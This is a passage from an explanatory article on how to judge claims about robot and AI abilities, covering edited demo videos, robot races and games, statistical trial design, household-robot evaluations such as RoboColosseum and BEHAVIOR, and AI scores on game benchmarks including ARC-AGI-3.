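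Boston Dynamics also publishes some of its robots' falls. In *Build It. Break It. Fix It*, an Atlas has a fall that looks catastrophic, but a technician judges the damage "very minor" and expects to repair it in half an hour. Outtakes show how a robot fails, which engineers and customers may want to know, but not how often, because someone selected them too. The statement that the vault worked about half of the time is more informative than any number of these clips.

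For the parkour video, engineers gave Atlas a small set of template movements, which it fitted to the platforms and gaps it saw. In the company's earlier dance and gymnastics videos, the robot constantly adjusted its balance but did not sense or react to its surroundings. People still planned the parkour course and the order of moves, and Futurism reported that Stephens called the result "kind of a choreographed routine".

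Scott Kuindersma, the head of the Atlas team, defended such stunts as a way to develop hardware and software that the company can use in its other robots. Parkour forces a robot to balance in many positions and switch smoothly between movements. He admitted that it leaves many important problems untouched, and said his team was not trying to solve everything at once. His case is a good one, because the video shows that Atlas's motors, joints and control software can handle a very demanding routine, which nobody could have established from a design on paper. The team also added a banked turn late in the project by adapting tools it had built for jogging, so at least some of the work carried over to a new movement.

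### Live on stage

A live show allows only one take, and the audience can film it. In January 2026 the carmaker XPeng presented its humanoid robot Iron in a choreographed walk at a shopping mall in Shenzhen. Phong Ngo (2026), in *China's Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut*, reports that Iron walked to the centre of the stage, turned to the crowd, lifted an arm and fell on its face before staff could catch it.

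Unitree's release video for the H2-X shows the robot flipping from a high platform, kicking in a car door and lifting the front of a vehicle. A day later, the robot lost part of a leg in a failed side flip during a kung fu demonstration at a conference that included Unitree's own partner summit. The company intends the H2-X for security and emergency rescue, where a robot cannot keep retrying a jump until it works. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, had spoken at the same conference about how hard it is to move robots from demonstrations to real use. Global Times reports that the company had not commented on the accident three days later. Unitree's shares rose 20% the day after the fall, so investors do not seem to have minded it.

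A success on stage is stronger evidence than the same success in an edited video, because the audience would have seen a failure. But it is still a single attempt at a routine the company chose, on a floor it could prepare. An operator can also be out of sight at a live show, as at the Optimus event.

### Human shape and human hands

People judge a humanoid's abilities partly by its body. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that a robot arm doing a dance move may just look cool, but when a humanoid does the same move, viewers assume it can do everything a human dancer could, "which is not true". He added that many startups exploit this assumption to raise money. Bill Ray, an analyst at Gartner, similarly told TechTarget that people who see a humanoid dance or run subconsciously assume it can also jump, climb and throw. Brooks complains about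 this confusion of performance with competence, which a humanlike body makes harder to avoid.

A robot's backflip is especially poor evidence that it can handle objects, because that requires different sensing, joints and training.

Balance depends mostly on the robot's own body. Sensors in the joints measure their angles, another sensor measures how the body is tilting and turning, and the engineers know the weight and length of every part. Contact with the outside world is simple too, usually just two feet on a hard floor. A robot can therefore do a backflip without vision.

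The RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) describes the method behind the Atlas routines that the institute helped to develop that year. Engineers start with a recording of a human movement and adapt it to the robot's proportions. A program then learns to make a simulated robot follow the recording without falling, using data from about 150 million simulator runs for each manoeuvre. The simulation is good enough that the finished program goes straight onto the real robot with no further training. The method is impressive, but learning to follow a recorded cartwheel teaches the program nothing about handling cups or shirts.

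A robot handling an object doesn't know its weight, stiffness or slipperiness in advance. The robot's fingers often hide the object from the camera just when the robot needs to see it, so touch matters much more. A shirt can lie in countless shapes, and small errors in simulating friction or cloth can ruin a grasp. Developers therefore rely heavily on people to show robots what to do. Toyota Research Institute, which works with Boston Dynamics on Atlas, says new skills come from human demonstrations. These are much scarcer than simulated backflips, and Xinrui Bi of AgiBot told AFP that robots cannot yet run fully on their own at scale because there is not enough data.

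Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any environment is much harder for a robot than doing a backflip in a single stage demonstration. Most people would expect the backflip to be harder.

### Races and games

Races, like public matches, make failures hard to hide because anyone can count the robots that finish. On 19 April 2026, 102 robot teams started a half-marathon in Beijing. *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026) reports that 47 of them (46%) completed the 21 kilometres. A year earlier, six out of 20 had finished.

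Of the 47 robots that finished, 29 (62%) were remotely controlled and 18 navigated by themselves, but the two groups finished at similar rates. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that about 40% of all the teams, or roughly 41, used autonomous navigation. About 44% of these teams finished, compared with about 48% of the others, so keeping a robot running for 21 kilometres seems to have been hard with or without a person steering.

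The first robot to finish China's robot half marathon, made by the phone maker Honor, was remote-controlled and took 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to 57:59, so the winner was another Honor robot that had navigated by itself and finished in 50:26. The human record is 57:20. Semafor's *China's robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) describes the winner as remote-controlled, probably because Semafor confused the two robots.

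Finishing the race can mean less for a robot than for a human runner, because robots can receive help or be substituted along the way. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) reports that the winner hit a barricade and fell during the final sprint, and that staff adjusted it before it continued. Engineers also changed some robots' batteries during the race. Fortune reported that in the 2025 race, the third robot across the line dropped to fourth because its team had used three substitutes and incurred a penalty of more than an hour.

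The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, had stricter rules. People's Daily Online's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) reports that robots had to complete every sports event autonomously except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races. In the events that simulated work, teams could still use teleoperation, but it counted half as much as autonomous operation in the scoring.

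Robots ran and jumped far better than at the first Games. The winning time in the 100 metres fell from 21.50 seconds to 8.64, and the best standing high jump rose from just under a metre to 3.40 metres. *Autonomous athletes* (Yuan, 2026) reports that all five finalists in the 100 metres beat Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds, so the improvement was not limited to one machine. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, was built for track events. Its makers had given it stronger joints and a lighter frame, which would not help it with tasks such as folding a towel.

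Even the running robots struggled when they also had a simple task for their hands. Only one team completed the 4×100-metre relay, and a member of that team told Global Times (*Games close, China's humanoid robots race on*, 2026) that passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges. The track was just 2.1 metres wide, and large robots following preset paths at speed could easily collide.

The firefighting event tested a wider mix of abilities. Each robot had 30 minutes at a real fire station to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) reports that of the 12 teams that competed on the Sunday, three finished. The Tiangong team's robot completed one of the three tasks. Rain and changing light impaired the robots' vision and handling, and one of the successful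 robots needed two attempts to aim the extinguisher. Part of the engineering problem, according to the report, is that delicate handwork needs small, precise joints, while movement and balance need powerful ones.

Other events gave a more favourable picture of robots' dexterity and reaction speed. The LinkerBot team drove 18 screws in five minutes without human intervention. In table tennis, all 12 teams used the same model of robot, with no remote control or preset actions, and each robot had about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path and swing. Sports in which a robot has to respond to an opponent can therefore test much more than balance.

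Robots from the company Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail events, all autonomously. The home event took more than 20 minutes and included organising items, handling clothes and returning to a task after an interruption. This is far better evidence than a backflip that robots can do housework. But Galbot's founder, Wang He, told Global Times that robots learn to handle clothes by training on data for that task, and may succeed less often when the objects or the room are unfamiliar.

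## Robot trials that count successes and failures

### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

In 2019 OpenAI released an uncut video of a humanoid robot hand solving a randomly scrambled Rubik's Cube. The lack of cuts rules out editing, but the hand may have failed in earlier attempts that weren't shown. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) describe a separate test in which they gave each version of the hand's control program ten trials and counted the failures. The best version completed a full scramble in two of its ten trials and at least half of the scramble in six.

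Each trial started with a solved cube that the hand had to scramble, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. Every trial used the same random sequence of 26 quarter turns. No cube needs more than 26 turns to solve, and hardly any need that many, so the 20% success rate is for the hardest case. The 60% success rate is for an easier test, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 turns. The full sequence also required the hand to flip the cube 17 times, making 43 steps in total. A hand that completed each step 96% of the time would finish all 43 only about 17% of the time, so even a 20% success rate required the hand to be fairly reliable at each step.

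These results are for a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the hand relied on cameras for this information, it got through half the scramble in two of ten trials and the full scramble in none.

A standard program, the Kociemba solver, computed the list of turns needed to solve the puzzle. The hand's neural network, which OpenAI had trained entirely in simulation, moved the fingers to carry them out. People find solving the puzzle much harder than turning its faces, so viewers could easily credit the network with solving it.

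The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked it with a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips in each case, but the researchers did not count successes, so these tests show only that the hand could do the task, not how often it would succeed.

A robot's score can depend heavily on its exact setup. In an earlier project, OpenAI had trained a program to make the same type of hand rotate a block into one requested position after another, and it averaged 18.8 successes before a failure. When Akkaya and colleagues reran that program after changes to the hardware and the simulation, it averaged 4.0. A difference between a new program's score and an old published one may therefore reflect a change in the equipment.

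### Eight successes in ten trials

Physical trials are slow, and researchers often run only ten per task. If a robot succeeds in eight of them, the true success rates reasonably compatible with that result run from 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). A robot with a true rate of 44% would succeed eight or more times in about one of every 40 such ten-trial tests, and a robot with a true rate of 97% would succeed eight or fewer times about as rarely. Wilson's method, another common way to calculate the interval, gives 49% to 94%, so by either method the robot might fail about half the time or almost never.

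Comparing two robots takes many more trials. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials that each one needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For success rates of 80% and 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 trials per robot. At five minutes each, the two sets would take about 33 hours, plus the time to put everything back after each trial.

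With ten trials each, the worse robot would tie with or beat the better one 38% of the time. With 50 each, a standard test would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Researchers need somewhat fewer trials if they give both robots identical starting positions, because then neither gets an easier set by luck.

### How to run a fair comparison

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute tested whether training on many tasks makes a robot better at a particular one. The team compared two kinds of policy (a trained program that decides how a robot moves). One kind learned a single task from scratch. The other, a "large behavior model", first learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks that the team had recorded itself. The team then fine-tuned it, or trained it further,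 on the task being tested. All of the real-world tests used a pair of robot arms at a table.

The team controlled the starting positions by showing the operator the current camera image with a picture of the intended scene laid over it. The operator moved the objects until the two matched. Every policy then attempted the task once from that position, in random order, before the team moved to the next position. The random order prevents changes in lighting or gripper wear from consistently favouring one policy.

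The operators didn't know which policy was running, so they couldn't knowingly favour the new one in judgement calls, such as when to stop a robot that seemed stuck. They scored each attempt with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. The answers gave a strict success rate and a partial score for the share of steps completed. Other people rescored about 27% of the attempts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

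The team ran 50 real trials per task for each policy and condition, about 1,800 in total, and more than 47,000 in simulation. Even 50 trials leave a wide margin of error. If a policy succeeds in 25 of them, the 95% interval for its success rate is 37% to 63%.

Across all tasks combined, the fine-tuned model beat the single-task policies, and it needed a third to a fifth as much task-specific data to match them. The single-task policy never completed one of the hardest tasks, setting a breakfast table. On that task, a large model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations got further than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

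The advantage was larger under unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on three of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions. When the team changed things like the lighting, colours and camera positions, it was clearly better on ten. A developer who tested only under normal conditions would have missed most of the benefit.

Without fine-tuning, the large model was no better overall than the single-task policies, and on real robots it was sometimes worse. Broad training alone had not produced a robot dependable at many tasks. Fine-tuning could also cause odd failures. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in a third of its attempts, and in 89 out of 200 the robot never left its starting position.

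The team made the tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. It could have raised or lowered the success rates by changing the starting positions, so they are not estimates of how well robots do kitchen work. The comparisons between policies are more meaningful, though the team did not measure how much a policy's score would change if it were retrained from scratch. The team warns that many robotics papers, which use far fewer trials, may be reporting statistical noise.

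### From images and words to motion

Many of the robots in recent trials use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, is a good example. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe how it controls a wheeled robot with two arms:

1. The model receives the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a command such as "place the dishes in the sink".
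2. It writes a smaller step in words, such as "pick up the cup".
3. A smaller network attached to it, the action expert, produces the next 50 sets of targets: positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and speeds for the wheeled base.
4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, 50 sets per second, and the process repeats.

The action expert uses flow matching. During training, the developers take a recorded sequence of movements, a, and a sequence of random numbers, ω, and blend them into τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the difference ω − a from the blend, which indicates how to adjust the numbers to recover the real movement. In use, it starts with random numbers and adjusts them ten times. This produces smooth motion quickly, whereas an ordinary language model would have to write out the movements one piece at a time.

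The model learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. Its developers also trained it on recordings from other kinds of robots and on captioned images and questions from the web. The web data helped it pick out objects, such as a funnel or safety goggles, that were not in any of the robot recordings.

### Homes the robot had never seen

Physical Intelligence argued in its announcement of *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even simple tasks in new settings or with new objects, rather than agility or dexterity. It therefore tested the model in three real homes absent from the training data, and in mock kitchens and bedrooms. The robot put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer and picked up laundry, with ten trials per task. Black and colleagues report that the robot succeeded consistently in each home and scored similarly in the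 mock rooms.

The scores are percentages of the available points, which can be much higher than success rates. The dishes task begins with four dishes and gives one point for picking up each dish and one for placing it in the sink. A robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would score 50%. The researchers also excluded some trials they cancelled because of robot breakdowns, lack of time or other problems. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing models, but a robot's owner would count a breakdown as a failure.

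Their best evidence of range comes from training versions of the model on recordings from between 3 and 104 locations. Scores in the unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. For that version, a home's unfamiliarity made almost no difference to performance on these chores. The chores were all in the training data, so the test does not show that the robot could do a new one.

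Physical Intelligence makes that stronger claim for its next model. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model can combine skills from different tasks to do things that were never in its training data, such as using new kitchen appliances. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model folded shirts with 80% success on a type of robot for which there was no folding data. The model failed to use an air fryer until people coached it through the task. It is also hard to be sure which tasks are new to a model trained on so many recordings.

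In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published a larger test of its Helix 2.5 model, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56%. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

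If all 420 trials were independent, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 61%. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because there were about 14 trials per home, and a robot that has trouble with one bed will probably have trouble with it again. Figure also tested a version with the same hardware and task training but no prior training on the company's large dataset of human behaviour. It succeeded 9% of the time, so the dataset made a large difference.

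As with π0.5, the homes and objects were new but the kinds of task were not. Within that limit, the claim covers a range of homes and objects and includes a success rate, which makes it much more useful than a video of one well-made bed. The robot still failed at 44% of its chores, and Figure has cautioned that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

### Shared tests on real robots

Figure and Physical Intelligence chose the tasks for their own tests. In a shared evaluation, other people choose the tasks and run several developers' models on the same equipment. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven universities picked any task and scene they liked for a standard robot arm, then ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. More than 600 of these comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single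 site did. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), from the companies Dexmal and Hugging Face, is another large evaluation on real robots.

The best of seven policies may still fail most of the time, so a ranking alone does not establish a success rate. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both rankings and success rates. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, their operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, food courts, homes and factories. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). The operators made up tasks with whatever objects were at hand, and nobody trained the models for those tasks.

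The researchers sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking and opening or closing things, and no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. The robots succeeded 31% of the time on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10. Since the operators recorded these ratings along with the results, some may have rated a task as harder because they had just watched two robots fail at it.

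In 901 comparisons with vision-language-action models (VLAs), the general-purpose models got further in 394, less far in 265 and equally far in 242. On average, Astra and Opus were clearly ahead of the VLAs, while Grok was behind. None of the general-purpose models was reliable on the robot tasks, but the results are evidence of breadth because these models also write code and prove theorems.

In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the five VLAs on 20 tasks. For each task, they recorded 100 demonstrations at the test site, with the same robot and surroundings, and then gave each model 25 trials. The table shows the share of trials that were complete successes, averaged over the five tasks for each robot.

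| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | 82% | 78% | 59% | 40% | 37% |
| Franka, a research arm | 42% | 84% | 54% | 16% | 41% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | 20% | 94% | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| Unitree G1, a walking humanoid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the pair of arms, π0.5 used a dustpan, cleared a table and worked a microwave door without failing in any of the 25 trials of each task. A company filming it under these conditions would rarely need a second take. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came first after fine-tuning but ranked last of the five VLAs in the open test. The two tests used different tasks and different starting versions of the models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. Still, a robot that almost never fails at a rehearsed task can be unreliable at tasks that a stranger makes up on the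 spot.

A model's success at one task was also a poor predictor of its success at others. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer every time but never got a marker into its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but got the marker into its holder 88% of the time.

Partial credit helps explain some failures. MolmoAct2 at least nearly closed a laptop in 24 of 25 trials but shut it completely in only seven, which gave it 80% of the points and a 28% success rate. The 80% would encourage a developer, since a small fix might solve the problem, but the 28% is the relevant figure for someone who wants the laptop shut.

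The humanoid failed all 625 of its trials, which involved putting a plate in a rack, carrying a box, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging up keys. Its maker, Unitree, also makes the somersaulting H2-X. For any one model on any one task, 25 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 11%, and another model or more demonstrations might produce better results. Still, the result supports the view that acrobatics are weak evidence of ability at household work.

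RoboColosseum is not fully independent of the developers. Several of its researchers also worked on MolmoAct2, which scored best among the VLAs in every category of the open test, and the models for two of the robots were trained on datasets made for MolmoAct2. Blinding the operators prevents them from favouring a model, but it cannot correct for an advantage in the choice of equipment or training data. When the test sites were split randomly in half, the two halves ranked about 85% of model pairs the same way for the Franka and YAM robots, but only 59% for the SO-101. Guessing would give 50%, so the SO-101 ranking deserves little weight.

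### A hundred simulated chores

The BEHAVIOR challenge tests longer chores in simulation, where resetting a kitchen takes no work and every entrant gets the same kitchen. The 2026 edition had 100 household tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a leading entry that succeeded in 454 of 1,000 attempts and completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once. Its developers could therefore make a video of it succeeding at any of those 88 tasks, although it failed in more than half of its attempts.

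The average also hides large differences between tasks. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) reports results from three rounds of validation for the second-placed entry. The entry made microwave popcorn in 90% to 100% of attempts and reshelved library books in 70% to 80%, but it chopped wood in at most 10% and never made a pizza. When putting away toys, it earned about 90% of the partial credit but finished the task in at most half of its attempts.

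The ninth-placed team used a single policy, based on π0.5, for nearly every task. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports a success rate of 27%. On the 50 tasks that were also in the 2025 challenge, the team's partial-credit score rose from 0.26 to 0.37 in a year, despite a shorter time limit. The organisers re-ran the top-ranked entries on private versions of the tasks, which guards against systems that have adapted too closely to the public ones.

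That team also had GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks on which the team's own policy performed poorly. Astra scored 0.64 on them, compared with 0.11 for π0.5. Such results depend partly on the harness. *RoboHarness* (2026) describes a harness for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and tests the two together on tasks from the 2025 challenge. They scored 0.87 at picking up trash, compared with 0.77 for that year's runner-up, but only 0.40 at turning on a radio, which the runner-up did perfectly. A person wrote a separate prompt for each task, and each was attempted only five times, so neither difference is strong evidence that either system is better at the task.

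Robots can score higher or lower in simulation than in reality. Toyota Research Institute's team found two tasks at which its robots did better in reality. One was turning a mug the right way up, where the simulator's time limit seems to have stopped attempts that would have succeeded.

### Counting interventions at work

Robots in factories or homes rarely go through a neat series of trials. The most useful figure in those settings is the intervention rate, or how often a person has to step in per hour or per task, but companies more often publish totals.

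BMW, for example, ran a ten-month pilot with Figure's previous robot at its South Carolina plant in 2025. According to Market Business News, the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. Such a record can't be produced by selecting a few good takes, so it is strong evidence of endurance at one task, in an area that BMW had fitted with extra safety barriers.

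The totals do not show how much help the robot needed. If a worker had to correct one part in 100, the worker would have intervened 900 times, or about once every 83 minutes. At one part in 10,000, the worker would have intervened nine times in ten months. One worker could look after dozens of robots at the lower rate but far fewer at the higher one, which would make the robots much more expensive to use.

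Physical Intelligence now lets other companies fine-tune its models for their own robots. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows some of these robots working in videos labelled with the location and playback speed. One video, for example, is labelled as filmed in Utah and played at double speed. The labels are useful, but they don't give intervention rates, which have to come from the companies' logs.

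For home robots, the number of requests for remote help could serve the same purpose. 1X, for instance, should have a record of how often NEO's owners booked a person to do a chore remotely, including in homes and on tasks that the company did not choose.

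## Tests on games the system has not seen before

Figure's robots worked in homes they had never entered, but only on kinds of chores they had practised. Games allow a stricter test of breadth, because designers can invent new rules for each game and computers can run the games easily. Researchers define a class of games, draw many from it, and compare an AI system's first attempt at each with people's first attempts.

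AlphaGo's developers trained it for the one game it would play. Developers can't train a system for a particular game they haven't seen, although they can train it for the kind of game they expect. Since 2005, researchers have held competitions in general game playing, in which one program must play many games without game-specific engineering. Recent tests apply the same idea to general-purpose language models that can also read images.

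### A hundred games from the app charts

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that the ideal test would draw on every game people could invent for one another. People design games as small versions of real activities, so a machine that played all of them well would need most of the abilities people use in life. The researchers' platform, AI GameStore, covers a small part of these games, mainly casual ones that a person can learn in minutes.

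The researchers started with the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, or 7,500 entries, and added 500 independent games from the Steam store. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used a language model to select games that a person could play within a few minutes without much special knowledge (which ruled out poker) and that would work as a small JavaScript program with a numerical score. This left 100 games. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write a simplified version of each, then played it and asked for corrections until it worked, which took about half an hour per game.

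Rebuilding the games avoided copyright problems and made it less likely that a model had been trained on the exact game. The researchers published 10 of them and kept the other 90 private.

The human players were 106 people recruited online. Each played ten games for 120 seconds, and about ten or eleven people tried each game. Seven models each played every game three times. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, the harness paused the game every second. The model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, and then chose the key presses for the next second.

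The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as people, because the game paused while they computed.

A model's overall score of 8.5% can combine very different results on individual games. The scores fell into two main groups. On 30–40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median, and on most of the others they scored between 10% and 30%. They could beat the median player on a few easy games, where a simple strategy carried out quickly was enough. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

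Slow reactions probably explain only a small part of the gap. Committing to a whole second of key presses in advance is a handicap in a fast game, but the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, where timing matters little.

### How to average a hundred scores

Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100 and combined a model's scores with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. If a model scores 200, 100, 1 and 1 on four games, its ordinary average is 302/4, or 75.5, which makes the model look close to the human median. Its geometric mean is the fourth root of 20,000, or about 12.

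A geometric mean is low when a system fails badly at many games, however well it does at the rest. That suits a test of range, where doubling the human score on one game should not compensate for making no progress on another. But a model that scored 12 on all four games would have the same geometric mean as the one in the example, so readers also need to see the distribution of scores.

The geometric mean would be zero if a model scored zero on even one game. Ying and colleagues therefore clip the scores, raising any score below 1 to 1 and lowering any above 10,000 to 10,000. If the floor were 0.1 instead of 1, and the model in the example had scored nothing on its two worst games, its mean would fall from 12 to about 4.

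Scores at the floor also pull down the overall figure of 8.5%. If the best model was at the floor on 35% of the games, its geometric mean on the rest must have been about 27% of the human level, which is still poor but about three times the overall figure.

The seven models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now badly out of date, as OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several stronger models since. The 8.5% figure dates from early 2026, so quoting it as a limit on what AI can do in unfamiliar games would be misleading. Scores on another test of unfamiliar games rose from under 1% to 100% during the year.

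### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

That test is the latest in the ARC-AGI series, which began with the puzzles Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and by 2024 the best contest entry had reached 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with rules that involve several steps. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the originals.

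AI systems have since done well on ARC-AGI-2 too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning contest score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026.

The foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, suspects that models' high scores on the older puzzles came partly from training on such puzzles. Its prompt for testing Gemini 3 Deep Think presented the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the correct ARC colour code, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the results. The model would then be familiar with puzzles like the private ones, even if it had never seen those exact puzzles.

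ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Neither people nor models receive instructions, so they have to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. The prompt for models starts "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

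The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They assumed only the knowledge that psychologists attribute to almost everyone, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

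Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for its contest. The private games are harder and use largely different mechanics, so studying the public ones should be of limited help. A score on the public games proves very little. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves.

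### What a score of 1% or 100% means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation included it only if at least two of them finished every level, though many games had six or more solvers. The 100% figure therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person would solve all of them.

Scores for AI systems also depend on efficiency. An AI's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI takes, up to a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth.

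The baseline is a fairly good player. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed a level by how few actions they took and uses the one just above the middle, such as the third of five. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a stricter baseline at launch, the second-best of ten players. Scores from before and after this change are not strictly comparable.

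A low score can therefore come from very different performances. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 7.8%, and a model that finished every level with about 3.6 times the baseline number of actions would get the same score. Alberto's conclusion in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model solved fewer than one game in ten can't be drawn from the score alone, without knowing how many levels the model completed.

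High scores are easier to interpret. Leaving the final level of one of the 55 semi-private games unfinished would lower a model's score by about half a percentage point, so a model that scores 99.9% must have finished every game, using no more than about as many actions as the human baseline.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best models scored no more than 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. Progress was slow at first, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. Scores then rose quickly. Alberto gives 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Opus 5, which solved five games that no model had solved before.

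On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model two scores, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. Faisal lists how the leading models stood when ARC Prize announced its annual results on 4 December.

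| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Even on the standard harness, the record rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months. For the three models with both scores, the gap between the two columns is about 30 to 48 points, which led to a dispute about what the test should measure.

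### What the provider adapter remembers

A modern language model reasons at length before it makes a move. The standard harness discards that reasoning after the move and keeps only what the model wrote in its reply. The model therefore has to record its useful conclusions in the reply or work them out again on the next turn.

The standard harness has also limited how much history the model can see. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the harness discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 boards would reach that limit. In a long game, the model could lose its record of the early levels, where it had learned what the keys do.

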